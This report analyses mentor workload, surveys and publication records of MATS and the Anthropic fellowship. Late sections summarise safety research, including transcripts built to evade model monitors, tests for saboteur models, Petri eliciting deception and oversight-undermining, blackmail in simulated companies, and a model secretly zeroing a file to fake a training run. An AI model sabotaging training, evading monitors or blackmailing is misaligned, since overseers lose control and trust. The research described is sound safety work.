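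| Task | Low (hours) | High (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled meetings | 48 | 48 |
| Choosing fellows | 4 | 20 |
| Preparing and pitching projects | 2 | 10 |
| Messages and unscheduled calls | 12 | 48 |
| Co-mentoring another project | 0 | 12 |
| Checking and editing papers | 4 | 24 |
| Endorsements and references | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 72 | 170 |
| Weekly average over 12 weeks | 6 | 14 |
| Share of a 40-hour week | 15% | 35% |

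For choosing fellows, the low figure includes 5 minutes for each of 12 applications and half an hour for each of 6 interviews. The high figure includes 12 minutes for each of 60 applications and half an hour for each of 16 interviews. The low and high figures for other work are 1 and 4 hours a week for messages and calls, 2 and 12 hours of the mentor's time for each paper, and half an hour and 2 hours for each fellow's endorsement and references. In the high case, the co-mentor also spends an hour a week in another team's meeting.

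With these assumptions, the four fellows together work between 11 and 27 hours for each mentor hour instead of 40. Messages and calls account for more than a third of the difference between the totals. They are also the hardest part to estimate, since a two-minute reply can interrupt an hour of the mentor's own work. A mentor's Slack habits may therefore have more effect on the time supervision really takes than the length of the weekly meeting, which is the figure mentors publish.

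Mentors' hours vary somewhat around the weekly averages. Mentors choose fellows months before the programme begins, and much of the writing comes after it ends. In an ordinary week in the middle of the programme, even a closely involved mentor would spend less than 14 hours. The week before a conference deadline could take much more time.

### How extensions lengthen the commitment

Supervision often continues long after the twelve-week main programme. MATS (2026) reports that about 75 per cent of fellows stay on for 6 to 12 months, and that these extensions account for about 60 per cent of the time fellows spend in the programme. The two figures are consistent if most extensions last six months. For every four fellows, the main programme takes 48 weeks in total, and three 26-week extensions add 78 weeks, or 62 per cent of the combined time. If the extensions lasted a year, they would make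 up 76 per cent.

Lab mentors stay involved with these fellows. According to MATS, fellows in Anthropic's stream frequently receive "continued mentorship" and funding to finish their projects. If the mentor in the example keeps up a 45-minute weekly meeting with each of the three who stay, that adds about 59 hours over six months or 117 over a year, both more than the 48 hours of meetings in the main programme. Fellows should need less guidance by then, so meetings every two weeks might be enough, which would halve the extra time.

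A mentor who regularly takes on new fellows also has to supervise several intakes at once. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he took eight new fellows roughly every six months, but had about 16 at the time because he wasn't very good at getting people to move on, which he called "kind of an issue".

MATS's general figures would give much the same result. The average number of fellows at any time is the number who arrive each month multiplied by the average number of months they stay. Eight fellows every six months is 1.33 a month, and the main programme lasts about 2.8 months. If three-quarters of fellows stay for six more months, the average stay is 2.8 + (0.75 × 6), or 7.3 months, and Nanda would have about 10 fellows at once. If they stay for twelve more, the average is 11.8 months and he would have about 16. The close match with his own count is partly luck, since his fellows can take extensions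 as short as three months and more than three-quarters of them may continue.

By the same calculation, a mentor who takes four fellows every six months has between five and eight at any time. At 45 minutes each plus a shared hour, that is roughly 5 to 7 hours of meetings a week all year, compared with 4 hours a week for twelve weeks at a time. MATS's move to three cohorts a year could increase this load. A mentor who took four fellows from every cohort would have 7 to 12 at once, though many mentors will presumably skip a cohort or take fewer people.

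### Whether supervision counts as lab work

No frontier lab appears to have published what share of their working time its researchers spend on fellows, or whether supervision counts in performance reviews. Supervision during the working day takes research time that the lab pays for, while supervision in the evening mainly takes the mentors' own time.

Supervision is most likely to count as part of a mentor's job in the labs' own fellowships, since the companies themselves advertise these programmes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how many hours it allows mentors for this work.

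It is less clear whether mentors who work through MATS supervise in personal or work time. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he could fit eight fellows into about one evening a week, which sounds like personal time. But he works in London, and the research phase he was recruiting for that summer was to take place in Berkeley. Six in the evening in London is ten in the morning in Berkeley for most of the year, so he may supervise in the evening because of the time difference rather than a rule at Google DeepMind. He also said that the company's safety team has a lot of freedom to decide what to work on. He was talking about research topics, but a team with that freedom may not need formal permission to supervise outsiders.

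MATS reported that in 2024 its extension fellows in London formally visited Google DeepMind's offices, where they met safety researchers and pitched their projects. The company evidently knew about the arrangement and was willing to help, but the visit doesn't establish that it sets aside time for mentoring.

Nanda's case also shows how much supervision can add to a mentor's official duties. In 2025, an interviewer said his team at Google DeepMind had about eight people, half the number of MATS fellows he was then supervising. At 90 minutes per pair, meetings alone would take 12 hours a week for 16 fellows. He jokes on his MATS page that he has spent "far too much time" on fellows, and adds that he is excited to take on more.

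A lab can also permit supervision without giving any credit for it. A researcher who spends four hours a week with fellows may look less productive at review time than a colleague who spends those hours on an internal project. Joint papers could make up for some of this, since the mentor is normally an author and the lab may count the paper as part of the mentor's own research. But that would do little for a mentor who spent twelve weeks helping a fellow discover that an idea didn't work.

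## Surveys and interviews of mentors and participants

MATS regularly asks its mentors and fellows what they think of the programme and of each other. Their answers are the closest thing to evidence on whether mentors consider the hours they spend supervising worthwhile. The most recent results cover only mentors' opinions of fellows, in four cohorts that ran between summer 2024 and early 2026. The last detailed results on what mentors gain appear to come from the winter 2023–24 programme, before Anthropic or OpenAI had a fellowship. Neither company seems to have published a survey of its mentors or fellows.

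### Mentors' ratings of fellows since 2024

MATS (2026) compiled the recent ratings in an unsigned analysis meant to improve how it selects fellows. Mentors scored each fellow out of 10 on skill in their field, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and MATS averaged the four scores. According to MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the mean stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in all four cohorts, with 76 to 106 evaluations in each. The share of fellows averaging 8 or more rose from 22 per cent in summer 2024 to 40 per cent in the latest cohort, with a dip in between.

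Mentors therefore seem fairly satisfied with their fellows, and MATS's growth has not changed that. It is harder to tell whether the fellows have stayed equally good, because a mentor may compare each fellow with others in the same cohort. The average rating would then barely change even if the whole cohort were stronger or weaker than the last.

The four scores are also strongly correlated. If mentors judged the four qualities independently, a single common factor would account for about a quarter of the variation. In MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, it accounts for 60 to 69 per cent, depending on the cohort. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. But some fellows may be good at everything, and the statistics can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a high score for carrying out research mostly means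 that the mentor thinks well of the fellow.

Mentors' ratings of fellows correlate only weakly with the grades that other reviewers give the research plans fellows write during the programme. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23 in the winter 2024–25 cohort, 0.11 in the next and 0.06 in the one after, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. MATS suggests that the reviewers may be measuring something different, such as how much the research would reduce risk from AI. It still considers the mentors' ratings the better guide to how a fellow did, which is reasonable because mentors see months of work and reviewers see one document.

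Mentors also can't predict these ratings very well when they choose fellows. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that information from applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts, with fewer than 60 fellows analysed in each. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but were almost unrelated to mentors' later opinions of the fellows. This may be partly because the test had already removed most of the weak programmers, so the remaining fellows differed too little for it to distinguish them. Even so, a mentor who spends 20 hours on selection instead of 4 may not get much better fellows.

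### What mentors said they gained

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, is the most detailed evaluation of the mentors' side. It covers a ten-week programme with 63 fellows. The introduction gives a total of 20 mentors, but a later list names 23, including Neel Nanda, David Lindner and Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic. Fifty-six fellows completed the final survey. The retrospective does not state how many mentors responded, but the percentages fit about 19 people for the general questions and about 15 for those on research managers.

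MATS asked mentors how likely they were to recommend the programme to other researchers, and the average answer was 8.2 out of 10. It also calculated a net promoter score by subtracting the percentage of mentors who answered 6 or below (detractors) from the percentage who answered 9 or 10 (promoters). The score was +37 on a scale from −100 to +100, which means there were seven more promoters than detractors among the 19 respondents.

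One mentor answered 2. Rocket and colleagues suspected the reason was unrelated to the programme's quality, but they kept the answer in. Without it, the average would be about 8.5 and the net promoter score would be +44, seven points higher.

The benefits mentors named most often were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. MATS had also asked what they hoped to get out of mentoring, and the hopes and results mostly matched. Slightly more mentors reported helping newcomers and gaining experience than had expected to, but many fewer reported progress on their own research agenda than had hoped for it. MATS attributed this shortfall mainly to first-time mentors who had expected more progress than was possible in ten weeks.

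That is the most discouraging result for a lab that sees supervision as a way to get more research done. It may be too pessimistic for the present programme, which is two weeks longer. MATS also seems to have asked mentors before most of the cohort's extension projects had finished, so they had to guess the value of papers that hadn't been written yet. One mentor expected at least one high-impact conference paper. Another said a project on testing interpretability methods wouldn't otherwise be getting done.

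Mentoring took time away from the mentors' other research. Without MATS, 74 per cent of the mentors said they would have spent the time on projects they were already pursuing elsewhere. When asked about taking one more fellow, 95 per cent said it would have slowed their own projects, and 20 per cent said it would have taken time from their other fellows.

On average, mentors thought their mentoring ability had improved by 18 per cent compared with a winter in which they had not mentored. Mentoring ability has no standard unit, so the figure is best read as a modest but noticeable improvement. One mentor estimated that the programme had brought forward their development as a mentor by three to six months, and thought this mattered more than the research. They planned to take two or three interns the following summer, when they might otherwise have had the confidence for only one or two.

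In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Mentoring MATS fellows could also benefit a mentor's lab, because a researcher who learns to supervise fellows can later supervise new employees.

### The value of research managers

Research managers were new in that programme. MATS had first tried the role in autumn 2023 with a lab mentor, Ethan Perez. A MATS staff member held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of his fellows and sent him a weekly report. Perez said the notes gave him "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins.

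Rocket and colleagues put similar questions to mentors and fellows that winter, first about the whole programme and then about the research managers.

| Question | Mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending MATS, average out of 10 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| Net promoter score for MATS | +37 | +74 |
| Likelihood of recommending research management, average out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Net promoter score for research management | +7 | +23 |
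| Extra work accomplished because of it, median | 10% | 10% |
| Extra productive hours over the ten weeks, median | 4 | 10 |
| Grant they would have accepted in its place, median | $3,000 | $1,000 |

The median mentor gained 4 hours over the ten-week programme, or 24 minutes a week. That is about a tenth of the 40 hours a mentor with four hours of meetings a week would spend in them. The average gain was 8.9 hours, more than twice the median, so a few mentors gained much more than the rest.

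Research managers saved mentors less time than might have been expected, partly because much of the managers' work was extra support for fellows that mentors would not have given anyway. When asked whether they would have spent the extra time with fellows themselves, 57 per cent of mentors said "probably not".

Mentors nevertheless valued the service highly. Those who reported extra hours valued each hour gained at $690 on average. MATS suggests that this is because mentors have well-paid jobs or value their productivity highly, but they probably also valued the information they received. One said that the research manager's weekly meetings brought up small problems and dissatisfactions that would otherwise have gone unnoticed or come out much later. Another switched from group meetings to individual ones after fellows asked for this through their research manager, which presumably helped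 the fellows but would have taken more of the mentor's time.

The main complaint about research managers concerned their expertise. Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40 per cent suggested that more research experience would help, and MATS said it would look for this in its next hires.

### What fellows reported

Fellows rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10, and 38 per cent called it the most valuable part of MATS. Half of the others said their peers were the most valuable part. In summer 2023, according to MATS, fellows rated their mentors 8.0, and 61 per cent said that at least half the programme's value came from their mentor.

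A later MATS survey, in 2024, received responses from 72 alumni of the first four cohorts, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of these, 82 per cent said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72 per cent for mentorship. The less useful mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or little experience of mentoring. The most valuable mentors had more of both, and MATS notes that they included several safety researchers at frontier labs.

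In the winter survey, the median fellow estimated that their mentor communicated with them for 2 hours a week, more than the single meeting most mentors advertise. Fellows most often said that their mentor "shaped" their research, while some said that the mentor assigned a topic or offered a list. One fellow was dissatisfied with the attention they got from a remote mentor. They had only 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end and spent most of it giving updates.

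Fellows rated their own abilities on ten-point scales at the start and end of the programme. Their average rating rose by 1.53 points for technical skill in their research area, 1.93 for knowledge of the field's main research agendas, and 1.25 for ability to explain how their work would make AI safer.

Nanda considers research taste the most useful thing a mentor can pass on, and fellows' ratings of their own taste rose by an average of 1.35 points. On MATS's scale, a 5 meant that a fellow could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily where to go next, and an 8 meant they could usually find and pursue a fruitful direction alone. The average gain is a little under half the difference between those two levels, which is a lot for ten weeks if the fellows rated themselves accurately.

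Fellows' ratings of themselves may not accurately measure how much they improved. Some scored themselves lower at the end, possibly because they had learned how much they didn't know, which would make the average gain too small. But people who have just spent ten weeks on a programme also have reason to believe it improved them, which could make the gain too large. Mentors scored the same abilities halfway through, with averages between 6.9 and 7.4, and tended to rate fellows higher than the fellows rated themselves. Mentors gave scores only once, so their scores can't confirm any improvement.

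In 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 who responded, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. In its commentary, MATS puts connections and credentials ahead of skills, though more respondents named skills than any other single benefit. Writing a reference takes a mentor perhaps an hour, and it seems to have been among the most useful things some fellows got from the programme.

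### What mentors thought fellows could do

Halfway through the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors assessed 56 fellows. They thought 43 (77 per cent) could produce a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 (41 per cent) could get a job offer from a lab's safety team, and 9 (16 per cent) could found a new AI safety research organisation.

MATS asked mentors what each fellow was likely to be able to achieve within a year "if they wanted to". The answers are opinions about ability, so a fellow who went back to a doctorate or joined a government institute would not prove the mentor wrong. A job offer also depends on how many people the labs are hiring.

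The publication figure can be roughly checked against a later count by MATS, in which about 65 per cent of 51 fellows whose last cohort was that programme or its extension had at least one publication of any kind. Fewer must have had a first-author paper at a top conference, even with two years to write one. Some of the shortfall could be because fellows chose other work, but mentors were probably also too optimistic.

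Mentors had reasons to rate their fellows generously. They had picked them from a pool in which MATS accepted only 15 per cent of applicants, so a low score would have reflected badly on their own choice. On the same form, they also rated how strongly they believed the fellow should receive further support from MATS or other funders, with an average of 8.1 out of 10, and a mentor who wanted a project to continue had little to gain from a low score.

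### What seven mentors looked for

Ratings give little idea of what mentors like or find lacking in a fellow. A contractor for MATS asked seven current and former mentors about this after the summer and autumn 2022 cohorts. The mentors, especially those who worked on language models, valued knowledge of machine learning. They also valued a concrete understanding of how AI could go wrong. But they talked about temperament and social skills so often that the interviewer was surprised, even though many of the questions were open-ended.

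One difference between fellows was persistence. Many lost heart when they didn't quickly find a promising direction, or when their first one or two ideas failed. The most promising fellows stayed curious and energetic even without a clear plan. When they got stuck, they read around the problem, wrote to people who might know the answer or asked another fellow. Others spent a long time trying to work everything out alone, and some rarely spoke to the rest of their stream.

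Mentors also wanted fellows to communicate better in meetings. A fellow who takes 20 minutes to explain their week leaves little time for advice on what to do next, and some mentors felt they were losing part of their limited time this way. Perez's rules about slides and ranked lists of next steps deal with the same problem.

The interviewer noticed that junior researchers tend to worry about different things than the mentors did, such as not being clever enough or not having a doctorate. Most of what the mentors found lacking is easier to learn. MATS has since added staff and workshops that cover some of it, so mentors might give different answers today. The results are useful mainly as a list of things that can go wrong, because there were only seven interviews and no count of how many mentors made each point.

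### Which way the biases push

Most of the weaknesses in these surveys make the programme look better than it is. Mentors volunteer, and those who expect to dislike the work don't apply. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and 57 mentored, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. Seven of the 23 mentors in winter 2023–24 had done it before, and someone who had a bad experience the first time is unlikely to have come back. Alumni surveys have a similar problem, because people with a good job and a published paper are more likely to reply. MATS treats its 2025 results as an upper bound.

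MATS also writes the questions and collects the answers itself, and it uses the results when it looks for funding and new mentors. Fellows who hope for an extension, and mentors who want more fellows next time, may be reluctant to criticize the program. This probably raises the ratings a little, although MATS publishes some unflattering results, such as mentors' disappointment about their own research agendas.

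The lack of a comparison group has a larger effect on the fellows' reported progress. Able people who spend ten weeks on research usually get better at it, with or without a mentor. When MATS asked fellows what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24 per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 per cent said the same with one. Some of them would have improved anyway, and a before-and-after survey includes that improvement in the apparent effect of MATS. In the 2024 alumni survey, 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" is weak evidence that the programme was necessary. Tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of the programme's effect.

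With only 19 mentors, a few answers can change the results noticeably. If one mentor had answered 8 instead of 9, the net promoter score would have been about five points lower. The mentors' average of 8.2 could easily have been 7.8 or 8.6 with a slightly different group.

Rocket and colleagues don't report lab mentors' answers separately, so it is also unclear whether they differed from other mentors' answers. Lab mentors may get less from the programme, since their employers can hire people and pay for computing, or more, since they have so little time for side projects. However, when readers asked whether fellows were too keen to work at the labs, co-author Ryan Kidd gave a partial breakdown of a different rating, of how strongly fellows were motivated by reducing the risks of AI. Lab mentors gave their fellows an average of 7.3 out of 10, compared with 8.0 from other mentors.

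Of the fellows who scored 5 or below, 63 per cent had a lab mentor, compared with 27 per cent of those who scored higher. Kidd thought that lab mentors were probably both stricter judges and more likely to have low-scoring fellows. One reader found the second explanation much more convincing. The 63 per cent could mean five out of only eight fellows, in which case two or three different scores would have removed most of the gap.

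## Publication records and the share of lab safety research

Author lists give a rough measure of how much of a lab's research comes from fellows, which surveys can't establish. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic published 19 items on its Alignment Science Blog. At least 12 (63 per cent) came out of its fellowship, and at least ten (53 per cent) had a fellow as first author. These figures cover only one blog over seven months, and other reasonable ways of counting put the share anywhere from about a quarter to more than three-quarters.

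### The count at Anthropic

The blog belongs to Anthropic's Alignment Science team, one of several safety groups at the company. Anthropic set it up for research notes and early findings that don't warrant a full publication, though many posts now accompany papers. The count uses the blog's index from early August and weights long papers and short notes equally. An item counts as fellowship work if the post, the paper or another Anthropic page says it came from the fellowship. It is "fellow-led" if its first author was a fellow. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work, and the last authors have usually supervised it.

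Several of the fellow-led items concern auditing, the search for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models with implanted habits, such as excessive deference, that they don't disclose when asked. Researchers can use the models to compare ways of finding such habits. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small add-on that makes a model report what it learned during fine-tuning. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for general types of question that lead a model to break its character guidelines. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports attempts to make artificial tests look more like real use.

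Other fellows studied how models fail. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) examined whether failing models consistently pursue the wrong goal or behave incoherently. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found that teams of AI agents reached business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested models in simulated workplaces for sabotage and assistance with fraud.

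The remaining fellow-led items propose or test remedies. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that, with little human help, reduces faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage to training. Callum Canavan and Aditya Shrivastava tested ways of steering models on tasks that humans can't check, and Anthropic reports that no technique did well on all three challenges the pair set.

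Anthropic also credits fellows with two other items, but the count does not settle who their first authors are. SLEIGHT-Bench, which Anthropic lists among fellows' published work, is a collection of transcripts designed to evade the systems that monitor models. The other item, which Anthropic calls an "Anthropic Fellows study", tested whether AI agents could do alignment research on their own. According to the blog's summary, the agents outperformed human researchers on the problem they were given.

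Three items don't identify anyone as a fellow. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examines how well safety training carries over to new situations. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tests whether Anthropic's pre-release checks could identify models trained to sabotage the company. A human working with an automated auditor found all three saboteurs and didn't wrongly flag either of the two harmless models. Both projects deal with Anthropic's training and release process, which fellows on external infrastructure would have trouble studying. An outside company, AE Studio, led the third project, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), with help from two Anthropic researchers.

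Four items in the count are unclassified: an update to the testing tool Petri, an essay on the personas of AI assistants, a framework for testing defences against subtle sabotage, and a study of poisoned training data. The fellows' share stays at 63 per cent if they worked on none of these and rises to 84 per cent if they worked on all four.

### How the definition changes the share

| What counts as fellows' work | Items | Share |
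|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every author, fellows' part only | About 4.4 of 19 | About 23% |
| A fellow is first author | At least 10 of 19 | At least 53% |
| The work came from the fellowship | At least 12 of 19 | At least 63% |
| The same, without the four unclassified items | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| At least one author is or used to be a fellow | At least 15 of 19 | At least 79% |
| The work came from the fellowship, papers only | At least 7 papers | Between 50% and 100% |

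The lowest figure comes from splitting the credit for each item equally among its authors. Seven of the fellow-led posts state everyone's affiliation or programme. Of their 32 author credits, 12 belong to fellows, 13 to Anthropic staff and 7 to people from other organisations. Fellows therefore get a little over a third of the credit even for projects they lead. If the other five fellowship items have a similar mix, and the unclassified ones have no fellows, the fellows' credit adds up to about 4.4 of the blog's 19 items.

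Equal credit is probably unfair to fellows, though. A fellow works on the project full time, while a mentor may spend only a few hours a week on it. Dividing credit by hours worked would give fellows nearly all of it for a typical fellow-led project. Neither method accounts for the value of the idea, which usually comes from the mentor.

Counting former fellows raises the share to at least 79 per cent, because all three items without a stated fellow include Alex Cloud or Minh Le, who both worked on subliminal learning as fellows. This higher share shows how much of the lab's published research involves people who came through the programme, but it overstates how much comes from supervised outsiders.

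The result is less certain if only papers are counted. At least seven of the 19 items have a full paper, and fellows led all seven. Kissane and colleagues published only a post and code. The fellows' share would be lowest if every item with no stated fellow or with unclear authorship also had a paper, and no other fellowship item did. Fellows would then have worked on 7 of 14 papers, or half. There is no sign that the high share depends on short posts.

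The best estimate is that at least 63 per cent of the work published on the Alignment Science Blog comes through the fellowship, and that fellows lead at least 53 per cent. These figures don't cover all of Anthropic's safety research. The company also publishes on its Frontier Red Team blog, where some fellows' security research appears, and its interpretability team has a separate series. For example, Uzay Macar and Li Yang led a fellowship project on how models detect concepts that researchers inject into their internal activity, but the paper isn't in the Alignment Science Blog's index.

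Unpublished research is a larger omission. Staff test models before release, build safeguards and study training runs, and much of this work is never published. If they had completed 19 internal projects over the same seven months, each as large as an average item on the blog and none involving fellows, the fellowship's share would be 12 of 38, or 32 per cent. The true amount of internal work is unknown, but counting it would almost certainly lower the share, because fellows are expected to produce public outputs and staff often aren't.

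Outsiders already contributed to Anthropic's safety research before the fellowship began in 2025, so their present share didn't grow from zero. In its 2024 announcement of the programme, Anthropic marked several earlier projects as collaborations between its future mentors and external researchers, including *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, posted on its blog that April.

### What author lists hide

The same person's listed affiliation can differ between publications from the same month, or between versions of the same work. In March 2026, the post by Rahn and colleagues listed Allison Qi under the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, while the post by Canavan and Shrivastava listed her under Anthropic. The blog version of Rahn and colleagues' work lists Henry Sleight under Constellation, but the paper lists him under the Fellows Program. Neither discrepancy changes the count, because other fellows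 led both projects. If a work had fewer authors, a similar discrepancy could move it from one category to another.

Email addresses don't reliably distinguish fellows from staff either. Judy Hanwen Shen and Daniel Zhu gave Anthropic addresses in their paper on AI organisations, though according to a note the work was done in the Anthropic Fellows and MATS programmes. They may have joined the staff before the paper came out, or Anthropic may have given them addresses as fellows. The blog version lists only names, so its readers wouldn't know that fellows were involved. For the same reason, some items that appear to be by staff alone could have fellows among their authors.

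Some authors belong to two categories. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists its first author as both a fellow and a member of Anthropic. This August paper falls outside the count, as does *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a fellow-led test of whether models can judge proposals for safety research. In that test, human researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77 per cent of pairs of proposals, and Anthropic's Fable 5 model agreed with the humans on 60 per cent.

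Two programmes can also claim the same paper. Canavan and Shrivastava did their research as part of both MATS and the Anthropic fellowship. Anthropic counts the original agentic misalignment study among its fellows' projects, and MATS lists it on a fellow's page. Anyone who adds up the two programmes' publications would count such papers twice.

Even an accurate author list doesn't record who had the idea, wrote the code or noticed the mistake that changed the conclusion. Li and colleagues name two staff members as equal advisers, which is more detail than most papers give. This separates advice from the fellows' work but doesn't show how much each side shaped the project.

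### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The count covers only Anthropic, not Google DeepMind or OpenAI. OpenAI's own fellowship can't have contributed anything between January and July 2026, since OpenAI scheduled its first cohort to start in September. Other outside scholars could still have contributed to OpenAI's research in that period, because its researchers also supervise people through MATS.

Google DeepMind is harder to assess because its fellows come through MATS, not a company programme with its own list of projects. The MATS publication list would be a good place to start, since it distinguishes fellows from other authors. One 2023 entry is for ActAdd, a method of steering a model by adding to its internal activations as it runs. Three of the paper's seven authors are fellows (Lisa Thiergart, David Udell and Ulisse Mini). The first author, Alexander Matt Turner, isn't marked as a fellow,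 so the paper would count as fellow-contributed but not fellow-led under the definitions used for Anthropic.

Calculating the share of Google DeepMind's safety research that involved outside fellows would require comparing entries like this one with all the safety research the company published in the same period. Neel Nanda's dozens of former fellows suggest a substantial number of joint papers, but the share also depends on the company's total output.

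It is also unclear what Google DeepMind has done with any particular paper by a fellow. According to MATS, Nanda's interests have shifted from basic science towards practical uses of interpretability, such as monitoring deployed systems for harmful behaviour. The company could plausibly use a method from a fellow in his stream for its own monitoring, but that isn't evidence that it has, so the examples of use below all come from Anthropic.

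### Anthropic's publication rates

Anthropic has given two figures for how many of its fellows publish. In the job description for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it wrote that over 80 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. In a later announcement, it wrote that over 65 per cent of the more than 200 participants since early 2025 had published work from their fellowship.

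The lower figure may reflect the time papers take to appear rather than a drop in fellows' productivity, since Anthropic's total includes people who have only recently finished or may still be in the programme. Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025 and published it about half a year later, in February 2026. On that schedule, a fellow who started in July 2026 would be unlikely to have a paper out before early 2027.

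Recent fellows who have not yet had time to publish could account for the whole drop from 80 to 65 per cent. Suppose there have been exactly 200 fellows, of whom 130 (65 per cent) have published. If 80 per cent of earlier fellows published, it would take about 163 of them to produce those 130. The other 37 could be recent fellows, and each cohort could still be equally productive in the end. The pilot was for only 10 to 15 people, so later cohorts must make up most of the total, and 37 recent fellows is plausible.

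The figures also measure slightly different things. A fellow could "produce" a paper that stays in draft, which would count towards the first figure but not the second. A fellow could also publish a benchmark or a tool without a paper, which might count only towards the second. These differences would move the later rate in opposite directions, so the wording alone can't explain the drop.

Part of the decline may still be real. The programme has expanded into areas such as security, where some findings may be too sensitive to release. Fellows now have four months instead of the pilot's six, and larger cohorts may include more projects that fail. Comparing each cohort's publication rate at a fixed time after it ended would help to separate these explanations.

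Neither percentage measures the fellows' share of Anthropic's research. A publication rate is the percentage of fellows who published, while a share of output is the percentage of the lab's publications that came from fellows. Suppose the 130 published fellows worked in teams of three and each team produced one paper, for a total of about 43. If Anthropic's staff published 20 other papers in that time, the fellows' share would be 68 per cent. If staff published 200, the share would fall to 18 per cent, but the publication rate would still be 65 per cent.

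The blog also covers only a small part of what fellows have published. The seven posts that state affiliations or programmes have 12 fellows among their authors. If the other five fellowship items have a similar number per item, the 12 items have about 20 fellows as authors, far fewer than 130. The rest must have published earlier, on Anthropic's other sites, or in papers the company didn't feature.

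### Petri

Petri has the best-documented use inside Anthropic of any fellows' project. It addresses the problem that a model can misbehave in far more situations than researchers can test by hand. Anthropic says the tool came out of the fellowship and was released in October 2025.

Petri lets a researcher test a model without building each test from scratch. The researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation, such as a model working as an accountant with a chance to hide an error from its manager. An auditor model simulates the situation for the model being tested over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. The researcher then reads the transcripts that look most worrying.

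In the first reported trial, Petri ran 111 seed instructions on 14 frontier models. Anthropic reports that Petri brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse. The trial showed that the tool could find many kinds of bad behaviour, but it couldn't measure how often they happen in real use, since Petri searches for situations likely to provoke them.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says the UK government's AI Security Institute also used an early version to build tests for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new ways to stop models from recognising that they are being tested.

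Later fellows have worked on the same weakness. Connor Kissane, supervised by Monte MacDiarmid and Fabien Roger, gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. He and his mentors used a "realism win rate" to measure how hard the resulting transcripts were to tell from real interactions. The rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent in tests for reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success without doing the task properly. The models cheated about as often as before. A lab can therefore adopt a fellow's project as a tool, and later fellows can work on its weaknesses.

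The fellows deserve only part of the credit for Petri, because Anthropic had already spent about a year building automated auditing agents and had used some in its assessment of Claude 4. Without the fellowship, staff would probably have built something similar, though perhaps later or without releasing it. Anthropic also says that another project, a fellow's work on responding to jailbreaks, contributed to its deployment safeguards.

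### Agentic misalignment and model specifications

The fellows' original study of agentic misalignment, in which models in simulated companies resorted to blackmail, led to more research by both fellows and staff. Anthropic's staff later worked on the same problem in training. Kutasov and colleagues describe agentic misalignment as one of several issues the company found when it assessed Claude 4 during training, so staff also had their own evidence of it. According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

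Aengus Lynch did the 2026 follow-up as part of the fellowship, working with Samuel Bowman of Anthropic and others. In one of their scenarios, an AI agent on a research team objects to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the team overrules it. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and recorded whether the agent interfered. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, 11 of them secretly. In one, it replaced a file with zeros, so that the training run appeared to succeed but left the model effectively unchanged.

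These results give a lab a specific failure to measure and try to fix, but they aren't a ranking of the models. The researchers developed the scenario by repeatedly testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may have been fitted to that model's weaknesses. Gemini's output also included a statement that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs.

As fellows, Chloe Li and Nevan Wichers worked with Sara Price, Samuel Marks and Jon Kutasov of Anthropic on why good behaviour in training sometimes fails to carry over to new situations. Developers often write a specification of how a model should behave, then train it on example conversations, but the examples can fit several different principles. A model trained to prefer cream cheese to Brie might learn to value affordability or American culture, or it might learn only the preference about cheese.

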